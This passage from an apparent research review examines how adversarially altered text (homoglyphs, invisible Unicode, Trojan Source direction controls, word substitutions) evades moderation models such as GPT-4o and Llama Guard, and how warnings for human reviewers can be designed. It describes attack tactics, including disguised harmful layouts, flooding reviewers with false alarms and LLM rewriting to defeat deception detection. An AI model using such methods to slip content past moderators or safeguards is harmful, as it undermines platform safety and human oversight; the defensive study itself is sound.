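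Yang and colleagues used crowd workers from the site Prolific to choose the layouts. In the first round, 120 people compared 108 combinations of layout and formatting, and the researchers kept 21. In the second, 250 people read one text at a time, said whether they recognised harmful content, and typed the words they had found. The researchers checked these answers by hand, because some people who reported full recognition had typed only a word or two or had copied the survey question. At least 80% of readers recognised the message in each of the ten best layouts, and 92% did in the best one.

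Moderation systems did far worse on the best layout. GPT-4o flagged 89% to 100% of the harmful messages in their plain form, depending on the category, but only 2% to 4% of the disguised ones. Llama Guard 3, an open moderation model, flagged none of the disguised messages. Microsoft's Azure service flagged the most, 12% to 17%. Newer models may do better, and a system that examined an image of the post would at least receive the highlighting.

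All the texts in the second round contained a harmful message, and the survey had told participants to look for one, so they might have reported harm simply because they expected it. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran two more surveys with the same warning and only harmless texts. The 122 people who answered in a yes-or-no format reported harm in 2.74% of their judgments, and the 125 who saw two comments together did so in 3.40%.

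Because these rates are low, the warning probably didn't produce the high recognition rates. But people might still miss the messages without a warning. Yang and colleagues say their results describe informed, attentive readers. Someone scrolling through reviews on a phone might recognise fewer messages.

The false positive rate of about 3% is much lower than the 21% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, probably because the questions differ. People can recognise a threat from its meaning, whereas an altered sentence may read like any other slightly clumsy one. As with the accent marks that misled OCR, people could still read text that misled the model. But many platforms send only flagged or uncertain posts to human moderators, so a post that the model confidently passes may reach the public without a moderator seeing it.

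### Who the readers were

None of these studies observed professional fact-checkers, moderators or peer reviewers at work. The participants also knew more about the task than a reviewer normally would.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers told or asked them | Share of texts altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 200 crowd workers, 178 people recruited through LinkedIn, universities and similar channels | a program had altered some texts | half, in the main part |
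| Tonni and colleagues, suspicion | crowd workers | a program had altered some sentences | four fifths |
| Tonni and colleagues, closeness | crowd workers | compare two versions with the changes marked | one in every pair |
| Lin and colleagues | 31 graduate students | find the altered paper, then the paragraph | one in every pair, then all |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,067 internet users | judge whether each address is safe | 11 of 18 addresses |
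| Yang and colleagues | crowd workers | look for harmful content | all, except in the harmless-only surveys |

Professional reviewers might notice more than these participants, since they know their subject and read closely. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people with professional-level English caught 64.6% of the altered texts, while the other groups, including native speakers, caught 55% to 57%. But reviewers rarely expect manipulation, and telling them to look for it may change what they notice. A fair baseline would come from reviewers who handled their usual material without knowing that researchers had altered a small part of it.

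## Turning a detector's output into a warning

The designers of a review system decide what the reviewer sees when a detector flags a text, based partly on how many of the flags are likely to be correct.

### How many warnings are right

Suppose an adversary has manipulated 100 of 10,000 texts. On news items, RTD-Guard had a true positive rate of roughly 98% and a false positive rate of roughly 10%. A detector with rates of 98% and 10% would flag 98 of the manipulated texts and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 98 of its 1,088 warnings would be correct. The table compares this case with a lower false positive rate and a rarer attack.

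| Manipulated texts per 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 98 | 990 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98 | about 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | about 1 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 1 | about 10 | 9% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

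P(manipulated | warning) = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b)).

In the first row, catching the last 2% of attacks would raise the share of correct warnings only from 9.0% to 9.2%. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does.

A detector with a very low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. At Boucher's request, GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, searched more than a billion public code changes from 2021 for suspicious direction controls. The false positive rate was below one in 100,000, but 98.8% of the 7,444 changes the search found were false positives. Some of the false positives came from genuine right-to-left text, and Boucher suspects that most came from programming tools that insert the controls incorrectly.

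### Choosing a threshold

A low share of correct warnings can still be acceptable if false alarms are cheap. Let M be the cost of missing a manipulated text, A the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that a particular text is manipulated. Warning the reviewer is worthwhile when p·M > (1 − p)·A, which means when

p > A / (A + M).

If a false alarm takes five minutes to check and a miss does as much harm as losing five hours of work, a warning is worth having on average when its chance of being right is above 5/305, or about 1.6%. Warnings that are right 9% of the time meet that standard.

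Detector scores are rarely probabilities, however. RTD-Guard's score, for example, is a squared change in confidence. Designers can instead test several thresholds on labelled texts and choose the one with the lowest expected cost per text:

b·(1 − t)·M + (1 − b)·f·A.

The next table uses the same costs and adds a stricter detector setting, which catches 90% of manipulated texts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

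| Detector | Cost in minutes, 100 of 10,000 manipulated | Cost in minutes, 1 of 10,000 manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 300 |
| 98% caught, 10% false positives | 5,550 | 5,006 |
| 90% caught, 1% false positives | 3,495 | 530 |
| 98% caught, 0.1% false positives | 650 | 56 |

The stricter setting is better in both columns, although it misses more attacks. When only one text in 10,000 is manipulated, both of the less precise settings are worse than having no detector. The calculation assumes that reviewers check every warning properly, and the benefit shrinks if they start to ignore warnings.

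Developers of the text editor Emacs disagreed about this trade-off. One wanted very few false positives. Heytings (2021) replied in *Unicode confusables and reordering characters considered harmful, a simple solution* that the program should miss nothing, because people who see no warning will feel safe. That position makes M infinite and the limit zero in the formula, so the program would have to warn about every text with any chance of being manipulated.

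### Warnings about hidden direction controls

The Emacs debate followed the publication of *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021). The paper describes how direction controls can hide from code reviewers what is processed by the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run.

In one example, a reviewer sees a comment followed by a condition that lets only administrators continue, but in the stored order of the characters, the condition is part of the comment. The compiler ignores comments, so the program treats every user as an administrator.

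The two researchers gave software makers 99 days to prepare before they published the attack on 1 November 2021. Boucher's thesis records the responses.

| Software | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | compiler | refuses to compile the code by default |
| Julia | compiler | forbids unclosed controls in comments and quoted text |
| GCC | compiler | warns by default |
| LLVM | compiler | added checks to a separate tool, clang-tidy |
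| GitHub | code hosting | shows a banner and marks the affected line |
| GitLab | code hosting | replaces each control with a visible symbol and highlights suspected homoglyphs |
| Bitbucket | code hosting | displays the code points, without any other warning |
| Visual Studio Code | editor | displays the code points in red and puts boxes around suspected homoglyphs |
| Emacs | editor | highlights suspicious controls |
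| Visual Studio, Sublime Text | editors | ignore the controls when displaying code |
| Java, Node.js | language platforms | declined, classing the problem as "not a bug" |
| Python | language | might address it in a later version |
| Go, C# | languages | made no commitment |

Rust could block the characters without disrupting many programmers. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) reports that only five packages in Rust's public collection had ever contained them, none maliciously. The error message also suggests an escape sequence, a visible code that produces the same character when the program runs, so a programmer with a legitimate use for the character can fix the file quickly.

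False alarms would do more harm in Node.js, which runs JavaScript without compiling it in advance, because an error would appear only when the program was already running. The Node.js project therefore recommends separate scanning tools. Oracle, which maintains Java, likewise argued that review tools should detect suspicious code.

The programmer Russ Cox took a similar view in his blog post *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), objecting that compilers are only one of many programs that act on text files. Rust's fix, for instance, apparently did not cover the configuration files that control how Rust programs are built. A project typically has one review tool and a few editors, so making the characters visible there takes less work than changing every program that reads the files, and it also covers configuration files.

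Boucher replies that a compiler fix protects people whatever editor they use, and he recommends defences at several stages. This seems right for code, where a compiler check and a mark in the review tool don't interfere with each other. Fact-checking has no equivalent of the compiler that can send a page back to its author, so it has to rely mostly on the display.

### Showing what is wrong

Manipulated text can also garble the warning that displays it. An engineer who helped write GCC's warning recounts in Red Hat's *prevent trojan source attacks gcc 12* (2022) that he tried an early version on Boucher and Anderson's examples and had trouble understanding the output, because it printed the deceptive line as the attacker wanted people to see it. He changed the output to show each control character as a visible code and keep the other characters in their stored order. Markers under the line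 show the exact location and name of each control character.

GitHub's warning is less specific because its banner applies to the whole file, though a reviewer can choose to display the code points. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advises users that they can ignore the warning if their use of the characters is intentional and well formed, which the code's author knows but a reviewer may not.

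Showing text in its stored order can also mislead readers. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives the example of an Arabic sentence stating that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If an editor marks the direction controls but cancels their effect, the sentence appears to state that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Leroy and Davis therefore recommend that editors keep the effect of invisible characters when making them visible.

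Showing the displayed and encoded versions side by side exposes an attack, as GCC's approach does, and preserves the meaning of honest text, as the other approach does. It also lets a reviewer who doesn't know Unicode see that the two versions differ.

Leroy and Davis prefer abbreviations to code point numbers, which few people can read. They suggest a faint mark for common characters, such as a thin bar for the zero-width non-joiner, and ideally no mark where the character has its expected effect. This keeps a Persian reader from seeing a warning on every other line.

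Homoglyphs are harder to warn about. Red Hat's engineer wrote a trial warning for function names that look alike, but GCC 12 did not include it because he could not decide when it should appear. Warning about every similar pair would flag many one-letter names, and warning only about names in the same part of the program might miss attacks.

Leroy and Davis suggest warning when a name looks like another name in use at the same point in the program. They call highlighting individual look-alike characters "ill-advised" because it raises too many false alarms in other scripts. People who write in those scripts would turn the warnings off, although they are most likely to type a look-alike by accident when switching keyboards.

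### What has changed since 2021

The Unicode project that produced Leroy and Davis's standard began after the disclosure. Its working group first revised existing specifications, then collected the advice in a new one (Unicode Consortium, 2023).

Visual Studio Code soon reduced its highlighting. According to *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), the editor no longer highlights a look-alike character in a word made up entirely of non-ASCII characters if at least one of them is clearly not ASCII. ASCII is the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. An ordinary Russian word is therefore not highlighted, but a Cyrillic о in "Lindstrom" still is.

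In *VSCode unicode characters highlight box* (Halonen 2024), a user of the proof-checking language Lean advises others to turn off VSCode's highlighting of look-alike characters because it puts boxes around common mathematical symbols. Another user calls the highlighting harmful to working in Lean. We can't tell from a forum exchange how many people followed the advice, but anyone who did also lost the warning for real homoglyphs.

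GitHub (2025) extended its file warning to hidden Unicode text in general, noting that AI systems in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears. Reviewers still have to open the file in another editor to see the hidden characters.

The new warning did not cover homoglyphs. Two weeks later, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, published *detecting malicious unicode* (2025). Heise's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* explains that replacing one letter of a web address in the code with a look-alike can send users to a different site, and that the change is hard for reviewers and automated checks to spot. Stenberg's project added its own automated check. GitHub told him the same day that it was working on a fix.

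Invisible characters have also appeared in real malware. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, cites GlassWorm, which used them to keep its malicious code from showing in editors.

*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes changing the Unicode standard so that software displays a misplaced invisible character as a missing-character symbol, usually a small box, instead of ignoring it. The proposal covers tag characters outside a valid emoji and variation selectors with nothing to modify. Every program that followed the standard would then show a basic warning without needing a separate detector.

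### Warnings for evidence

A review system can block a suspicious text, repair it silently, repair it and disclose the change, or leave it alone and warn the reviewer. The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct and whether the original text can be recovered.

| Response | Word substitutions | Encoding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Block | discards about ten clean texts for each manipulated one, at the rates in the first example | works if the writer can correct and resubmit the text |
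| Repair silently | presents guesses as evidence | may restore the correct verdict but conceals the tampering |
| Repair and disclose | suitable only for a suggestion marked as a guess | usually the best choice |
| Warn without repairing | usually the best choice | suits characters with several possible readings |

A warning about an encoding change can be nearly certain because the change is a fact about the file. If the surname "Lindstrom" contains a Cyrillic о, a program can show the stored and restored versions side by side and mark the letter. It can also show that restoring the letter changes the verdict from "not enough information" to "refuted". It can't establish who changed the letter or why, so the warning should describe the character and not accuse the source.

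For a word substitution, the warning should leave the text unchanged and mark the suspicious words. In the King James example, it might read, "The verdict changes when the system ignores 'broad activist'. These words may not be original." The reviewer then knows which words to check against another source, which they couldn't learn from a score of 0.25.

The warning should state that the marks may be incomplete, because a detector can correctly flag a text but miss some of the altered words, as RTD-Guard did in the cycling report. Otherwise, a reviewer might trust an altered word that isn't marked. RDE produces one score for the whole text, so it can't mark individual words. A warning based on RDE can only advise the reviewer to compare the text with another source.

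### Deliberate false alarms

A warning system also lets attackers make reviewers distrust honest evidence by adding harmless triggers to it. A zero-width space inside an English word is enough, and inserting one requires no search program or access to the model.

An attacker may be able to make reviewers doubt a genuine sentence without editing the original page. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments, adding imperceptibly altered copies of sentences beside the originals had almost no effect on the verdicts. But if a system displays warnings on those copies, reviewers may start to distrust the originals too.

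Blocking makes this attack stronger. If a system discards every page with a suspicious character, an attacker can hide the evidence on a true page by adding one, without having to mislead the model. Rust avoids this problem because programmers can correct their own files, but a fact-checker can't wait for a newspaper to clean up an old article.

Attackers can also flood the reviewers with warnings. Suppose a system produces 98 correct warnings and 10 false ones a day, and its reviewers can check 200. An attacker then submits 2,000 harmless posts, each with one invisible character that triggers a warning. If the reviewers check 200 of the 2,108 warnings at random, they will find about nine of the 98 manipulated texts. The operators might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

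For encoding changes, a system can counter both tactics by cleaning each text and running the model on both versions. If the verdicts match, it can log the characters and show at most a small note. If they differ, the warning goes to the top of the queue. An attacker who wants a prominent warning then has to change the model's verdict, which is harder than adding a character. Grouping warnings by account or source would also reduce a flood from one sender to a few entries.

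This defence depends on repairing the text accurately, so it works less well against word substitutions. An attacker who can query the detector, as in the *RedHerring Attack* scenario, could search for odd but harmless wording that triggers a warning even though the classifier labels the text correctly. The reviewer would then have no restored version to show that nothing important had changed.

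## Whether warnings help reviewers find manipulation

A warning helps if reviewers who see it make better decisions than reviewers who don't. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same mix of clean and altered texts, show warnings to only one group, and compare their decisions. A limited search found no experiment that measured the decisions of reviewers who had been warned about adversarially altered text.

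The available evidence comes from similar tasks, mainly reviewing code, detecting lies and handling suspicious emails. It suggests that warnings can change people's decisions a great deal, at least while the warnings are new and rarely wrong.

### Studies without an unwarned group

The studies of how people read altered text can't show what a warning adds, because the researchers told every participant what to look for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more vigilant than usual.

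Lin and colleagues also had no unwarned group, but their students had the option of answering that they couldn't tell, and those answers are informative. When the students compared a clean paper with one that BERT-Attack had altered, 72% of the answers were "can't tell". When they later looked for the altered paragraph in a paper they knew to be altered, only 10% of the answers were "can't tell", but just 8% of the paragraphs they chose were the right ones. (The accuracy figures seem to leave out undecided students, since the two shares otherwise add up to more than 100% for some attacks.)

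With TextFooler, the undecided share fell from 45% to 7%. The biblical style was an exception, where the undecided share rose from 24% to 34%.

The two tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence of how a warning affects reviewers. It suggests that knowing about an attack can make people more willing to flag a passage without making them much better at finding the altered one. A reviewer told only that "this manuscript may contain altered words" is in much the same position as these students, which is another reason for a warning to mark the suspicious words.

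### Asking code reviewers to look for security problems

The closest evidence from professionals comes from code review. *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) tested whether developers find more security flaws when asked to look for them. Of the 150 participants, 71% had at least three years of professional experience and 65% reviewed code daily.

All participants reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code, which handled registrations for a web service. The researchers had put two flaws in it. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

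The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups. One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also received a checklist, with 22 items for one group and seven for the other. Both checklists covered both flaws, and the shorter one contained only items relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
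|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The published table gives 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

In Braz and colleagues' study, the instruction tripled the share of developers who found at least one flaw, from 24% (8 of the 33 without it) to 72% (84 of the 117 with it). They report that the instruction made developers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, calculated by dividing the odds with the instruction (84/33 = 2.55) by the odds without it (8/25 = 0.32).

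The checklists made no significant difference, even though they pointed to the types of flaw in the code. Of the 76 developers who had one, 32 found it helpful. A few others read it only after the review or ignored it.

The developers' explanations suggest why a simple instruction helped so much. Those in the uninstructed group most often said they missed the logged password because they were paying attention to something else, such as the structure of the code. The instruction corrected that, but it couldn't supply missing knowledge. Several developers who looked for security problems still accepted MD5 because they didn't know it was weak.

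A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to a swapped word in manipulated text, but a reviewer who doesn't know the subject may look at the word and still accept it.

The experiment measured whether developers found the flaws and how long their reviews took. It did not measure whether they would have approved the code. Developers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password, but the instruction still had a clear effect after the researchers accounted for review time.

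The main gap is that every developer reviewed code with both flaws, so the results don't show how often the instruction would lead people to object to harmless code. That could matter a great deal for altered text. When Tonni and colleagues told crowd workers that most sentences were altered, the workers also became more suspicious of the original sentences.

An instruction to look for problems is weaker than a warning that a particular text contains one. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that came closer to testing such a warning. Developers who had missed a common vulnerability learned that the code contained one and looked again, and many then found it. But no group looked again without being told this, so some of these developers might have found the flaw anyway.

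### When the attacker knows what readers look for

An adversary can adapt to what reviewers look for, whereas the flaws in the Java code stayed the same. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested a simple rule for recognising invented stories and then had a language model rewrite the stories to defeat it.

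The researchers used 243 true stories that people had written about recent events in their lives, and 262 stories by people who had read only a summary of someone else's experience and made up the rest. In the main experiment, 981 online participants each judged ten stories. Some rated how truthful each story seemed. The others followed a rule from earlier research and rated only how detailed each story was, because true stories tend to contain more detail.

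With the original stories, the direct judgments had an AUC of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The rule raised this to 0.58, a significant but modest improvement.

The researchers then had GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented stories and left the true ones unchanged. When they asked the model only to make the stories seem truthful, people who judged truthfulness directly rated the invented stories as more truthful than the true ones. When the researchers told the model to add details nobody could check, people performed at chance with or without the rule.

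In a second experiment, with 302 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o that readers would treat detail as a sign of truth, and had it rewrite the stories to mislead them. All the participants used this rule, and their AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. When GPT-4o rewrote the stories to mislead a software classifier instead, people using the rule reached an AUC of 0.61.

The classifier showed the same pattern. It was right about 64% of the original stories, 63% of those rewritten to mislead people, and 51% of those rewritten to mislead the classifier. Rewriting stories to mislead either people or the classifier had little effect on the other, which is a reason to combine them. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test stories rewritten to mislead both at once.

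These participants were members of the public, and the experiments measured their ratings, not what they would do with a story. They knew that some stories were invented but learned about the rewriting only afterwards, so the study tests a rule for judging truth, not a warning about manipulation.

A warning that tells reviewers to "look for unusual synonyms" gives them a single cue, and it could stop working once attackers learn to avoid unusual synonyms. Marking the exact words that changed the verdict is harder to defeat in this way because reviewers don't have to recognise a cue, but the warning then depends on the detector to find those words.

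### Banners above suspicious emails

The best evidence on warnings in everyday work comes from email. Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many email programs show a banner above messages that look suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. Companies also send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails, so researchers can measure what people do when they don't know they're in an experiment.

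*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight imitation phishing emails. A random third of the employees saw no warning on these emails. Another third saw a short warning to be careful because the message looked suspicious, and the rest saw a detailed warning that also listed reasons for suspicion, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address.

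The percentages in the table are based on each third receiving the same number of emails, which is very nearly true. Dangerous actions included entering a password on the fake website and enabling macros, which are small programs inside a document.

| Warning | Clicks | Share of emails clicked | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

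Both warnings prevented about two thirds of the clicks, with no statistically significant difference between them. As with the checklists in code review, adding detail to a simple prompt helped little.

Explaining the danger may help more when the warning also keeps people from opening the email. *APOLLO* (2024) describes a study in which warnings that did both worked better than an earlier type of email warning. The study changed both features at once, so it doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

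*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports a similar test at a German university hospital. The researchers divided 7,044 email accounts into 12 groups of 587 and sent everyone an email about a voucher for the hospital cafeteria. In the group with no protection, 16.5% tried to log in on the fake website.

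| Protection | Reduction in login attempts |
|---|---|
| Warning banner, plain text | 80% |
| Warning banner, coloured | 83% |
| Coloured banner, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy sender address" | 94% |
| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |
| Disabled links | 61% |
| Banner stating that the email came from outside | 53% |
| Warning page after the click | 44% |
| "[EXTERNAL]" in the subject line | 17%, not significant |

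Two of these banners appeared in the body of the email, and the one that warned of phishing prevented more login attempts than the one that only stated where the email came from. Every message from outside the hospital can carry the second kind of banner, so it reveals little about any particular message. In fact-checking, a general notice that "web pages may contain manipulated text" would have the same weakness.

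Tolsdorf and colleagues also found that some people clicked on the link but stopped before logging in. In one group, only 46% of those who clicked went on to the login step. A warning can apparently make people cautious even when it doesn't stop them from clicking. A reviewer might similarly open a flagged page but compare it with another source before accepting it.

Raw click rates are hard to compare between organisations because they depend heavily on the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment with 7,225 students in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but the rate was 37.3% for an email that threatened their course registration. Reductions within one study are more informative because every group received the same messages.

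Unlike the other experiments, both field studies measured real decisions. But their participants were ordinary employees, whose decision was easier than a reviewer's. An employee usually loses nothing by ignoring a flagged email, whereas a fact-checker who ignores a flagged page may lose the evidence that refutes a false claim. A large fall in clicks therefore doesn't mean that warnings would improve reviewers' verdicts by a similar amount.

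The warnings in these studies were also unrealistically accurate. The company Lain and colleagues studied put its banners only on the imitation phishing emails, never on legitimate ones, and some employees may have learned to associate the banners with company exercises. Tolsdorf and colleagues didn't test false alarms or repeated exposure, and they consider their results an upper bound on how well the measures would work in practice.

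### What repetition does to a warning

People who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it, which psychologists call habituation. APOLLO cites experiments by Anderson and colleagues in which people habituated more slowly to warnings whose appearance changed. When APOLLO came out in 2024, its authors knew of no browser or email program whose phishing warnings changed in appearance.

The size of the habituation effect is uncertain. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 attempt to repeat an experiment on habituation to security warnings. The attempt apparently did not reproduce the original result, but it used a different payment scheme for participants and a different statistical test, so the discrepancy is hard to interpret.

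A short experiment can't measure habituation at all, because its participants are new to the warning. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the two effects mathematically. Let δ be a tool's effect on people who see it for the first time, and τ its effect on people who have used it repeatedly. Then

τ = δ + Δ,

where Δ is the effect of habituation. In the simplest case, repeated use changes only how often people go along with the tool. If going along with it improves decisions by c on average, and the share of cases in which people do so is p₁ at first and p₂ later, then

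Δ = c·(p₂ − p₁).

Suppose following a warning raises a reviewer's chance of a correct verdict by 50 percentage points, and new reviewers follow 80% of warnings while experienced reviewers follow 50%. Warnings then raise the average chance of a correct verdict by 40 points for new reviewers and 25 points for experienced ones, so the change with experience, Δ, is −15 points. A one-afternoon trial would measure only the 40-point improvement.

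The paper applies this model to alert fatigue, in which people increasingly ignore a tool, and to automation bias, in which they follow it too readily. It also notes that repeated exposure could help if people learned when the tool was likely to be right. The model shows what to measure, but because its decision-makers are simulated, it doesn't show what real people would do. To apply it to warnings about altered text, researchers would need to compare reviewers who had used the warnings for weeks, reviewers seeing them for the first time, and reviewers without any.

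The field data on fatigue are mixed but not discouraging. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees kept using it at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Those who learned that an earlier report had been correct reported more. However, most employees had little chance to tire of the task, since 90% of those who used the button sent six reports or fewer, while a content moderator might see that many warnings in an hour.

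Showing fewer warnings might slow habituation, which is another reason to reserve the most prominent warnings for alterations that change the verdict.

### Inaccurate warnings and rare attacks

False alarms can lead reviewers to reject honest evidence or, if there are many, to ignore correct warnings too. Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings when few texts are manipulated, as the earlier calculations showed.

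*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025) provides some evidence for the first kind of harm. In its online experiment, 489 people judged emails with automated advice. One group received general advice, another received accurate advice about the particular email, and a third received realistic advice, which was sometimes wrong. Advice about the particular email helped more than general advice, but errors in it could lower people's accuracy.

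This experiment measured how well members of the public detected manipulation and how confident they were. It supports using specific warnings, provided they are accurate.

Short experiments can't easily show how reviewers respond to many false alarms over a long period. A reviewer who has checked 50 warnings and found 50 clean texts has good reason to spend less time on the next one. This is sensible for ordinary texts, but it does the most harm when a real attack appears.

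People can become worse at finding something because it is rare, even when there are no false alarms. In visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Reading is a different task, but a reviewer who almost never sees a manipulated text might also stop looking carefully.

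*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) reports a partial test with emails. The researchers had people click on, highlight or type a link's address to make them look at it. In a longer follow-up study, participants handled three times as many legitimate emails. All groups did slightly worse than before on the emails that appeared in both studies, but the people with inspection tasks still fell for 35% fewer phishing emails than those without.

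The tasks also made people reject more legitimate emails, but in the longer follow-up this side effect did not grow, and each task took the same amount of time as before. The follow-up changed both the session length and the proportion of phishing emails, so it can't separate the effects of fatigue and rarity. Phishing emails were probably still far more common in the follow-up than manipulated pages are in a newsroom's daily work.

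The inspection tasks suggest a possible addition to warnings, which is to require fact-checkers to select the sentence that decides a claim before they submit a verdict. This would take time on every claim, including those with no manipulated text, so it would make most sense where a mistake could do serious harm.

### When the detector is silent

Reviewers may also miss manipulations that they would have caught without a detector if the absence of a warning makes them feel safe, as one of the Emacs developers feared.

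*Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024) suggests that people rely heavily on warnings when they read email in virtual reality headsets. About 75% of the participants who came across a warning indicated that they would not interact with the email, compared with only 20% of those who came across none.

The comparison doesn't prove that the missing warning made people careless, since they might have been just as trusting if the email program had never shown warnings. At least some of the warnings people followed were false alarms, because the researchers had deliberately sent each participant a harmless email that the provider would mark as phishing.

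Lain and colleagues found a more direct sign of misplaced confidence, though it came from training rather than warnings. Half of the employees saw a page of advice whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half went on to click more often than the other, 3,593 times compared with 3,087. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so misplaced confidence is a tentative explanation for the extra clicks.

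The same company's IT staff worked more like professional reviewers. Software checked the emails that employees had reported, and the staff could overrule it. Of 7,191 reports about emails other than the imitations, the staff decided 689 and overruled the software in 50 of these. The researchers treated the final decisions as correct, so the figures don't show how many of the software's mistakes went unnoticed.

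A simple calculation shows when reliance on silence would cancel the benefit of a detector. Suppose that reviewers recognise a share u of manipulated texts without any help. With a detector that flags a share t of them, reviewers recognise a share a of the flagged ones and a share v of the unflagged ones. In total they recognise

t·a + (1 − t)·v.

If a is larger than v, the detector helps only when

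t > (u − v)/(a − v).

Suppose reviewers working alone would catch 60% of manipulated texts. With a detector, they confirm 90% of the manipulated texts it flags but catch only 20% of those it misses, because they have relaxed. The detector then helps only if it flags more than 57% of manipulated texts. Reviewers catch 89% in total if it flags 98%, but only 41%, fewer than they would alone, if it flags 30%.

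Both detection rates are realistic. RTD-Guard came close to the first on familiar word-substitution attacks, and RAGDefender came close to the second on planted falsehoods it was not designed for. Reviewers who learn to trust a detector on familiar attacks could therefore be most vulnerable when a new kind of attack appears.

The values of a and v in this example are invented. Researchers could measure v by leaving some manipulated texts unflagged and comparing how often reviewers with and without the detector noticed them. If v equalled u, the absence of a warning would not make reviewers less likely to notice manipulation, and the detector would help whenever its warnings made them more likely to recognise the texts it flagged.

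## How warnings change trust in evidence

A warning can make a reviewer believe a text less, whether or not the text is true. For example, an attacker might put a Cyrillic о in the surname "Lindstrom" in a true sentence that refutes a claim about Murda Beatz. The sentence is still true and still refutes the claim, so a reviewer who discards it because of a warning does what the attacker wanted.

Warnings can also affect belief in honest texts that a detector flags by mistake and in texts it doesn't flag at all. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public judged headlines, posts or websites. These experiments used warnings about false or AI-generated content, not altered text.

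### Belief in flagged texts

Warnings from professional fact-checkers generally reduce belief in false stories. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. According to MIT Sloan, the warnings reduced belief even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), an earlier review by the same researchers, also concluded that labels reduce how much people believe and spread misinformation.

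Warnings can have only a small effect on trust. In the first of two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under half of the false headlines. The headlines with this warning had an average rating of 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in a group that saw no warnings. Many participants may not have noticed the warning.

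The second experiment stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The stamp reduced the proportion they would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%. The two experiments measured different things, so the larger effect can't be attributed to the bolder warning alone.

### Warnings that interrupt

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared warnings beside the content with warnings that block access to it. Forty students looked up facts on Google. Half saw an icon and a line of text beside a search result. The other half saw a red page after clicking a result and had to dismiss it to continue. Each student encountered two warnings.

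| | Warning beside the result | Warning that blocked the page |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to the flagged page | 33 of 40 times | 18 of 40 times |
| Visited another source | 11 of 40 times | 23 of 40 times |
| Students who knew the warning was about disinformation | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

All 20 students in the second group noticed the red page, but seven of them took it for a warning about a virus or some other harm and quickly went back without reading it.

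A larger online experiment with 238 people tested eight warning designs, all of which blocked the page. Participants looked at more than one source in 86% of the searches with a warning and 19% of those without one.

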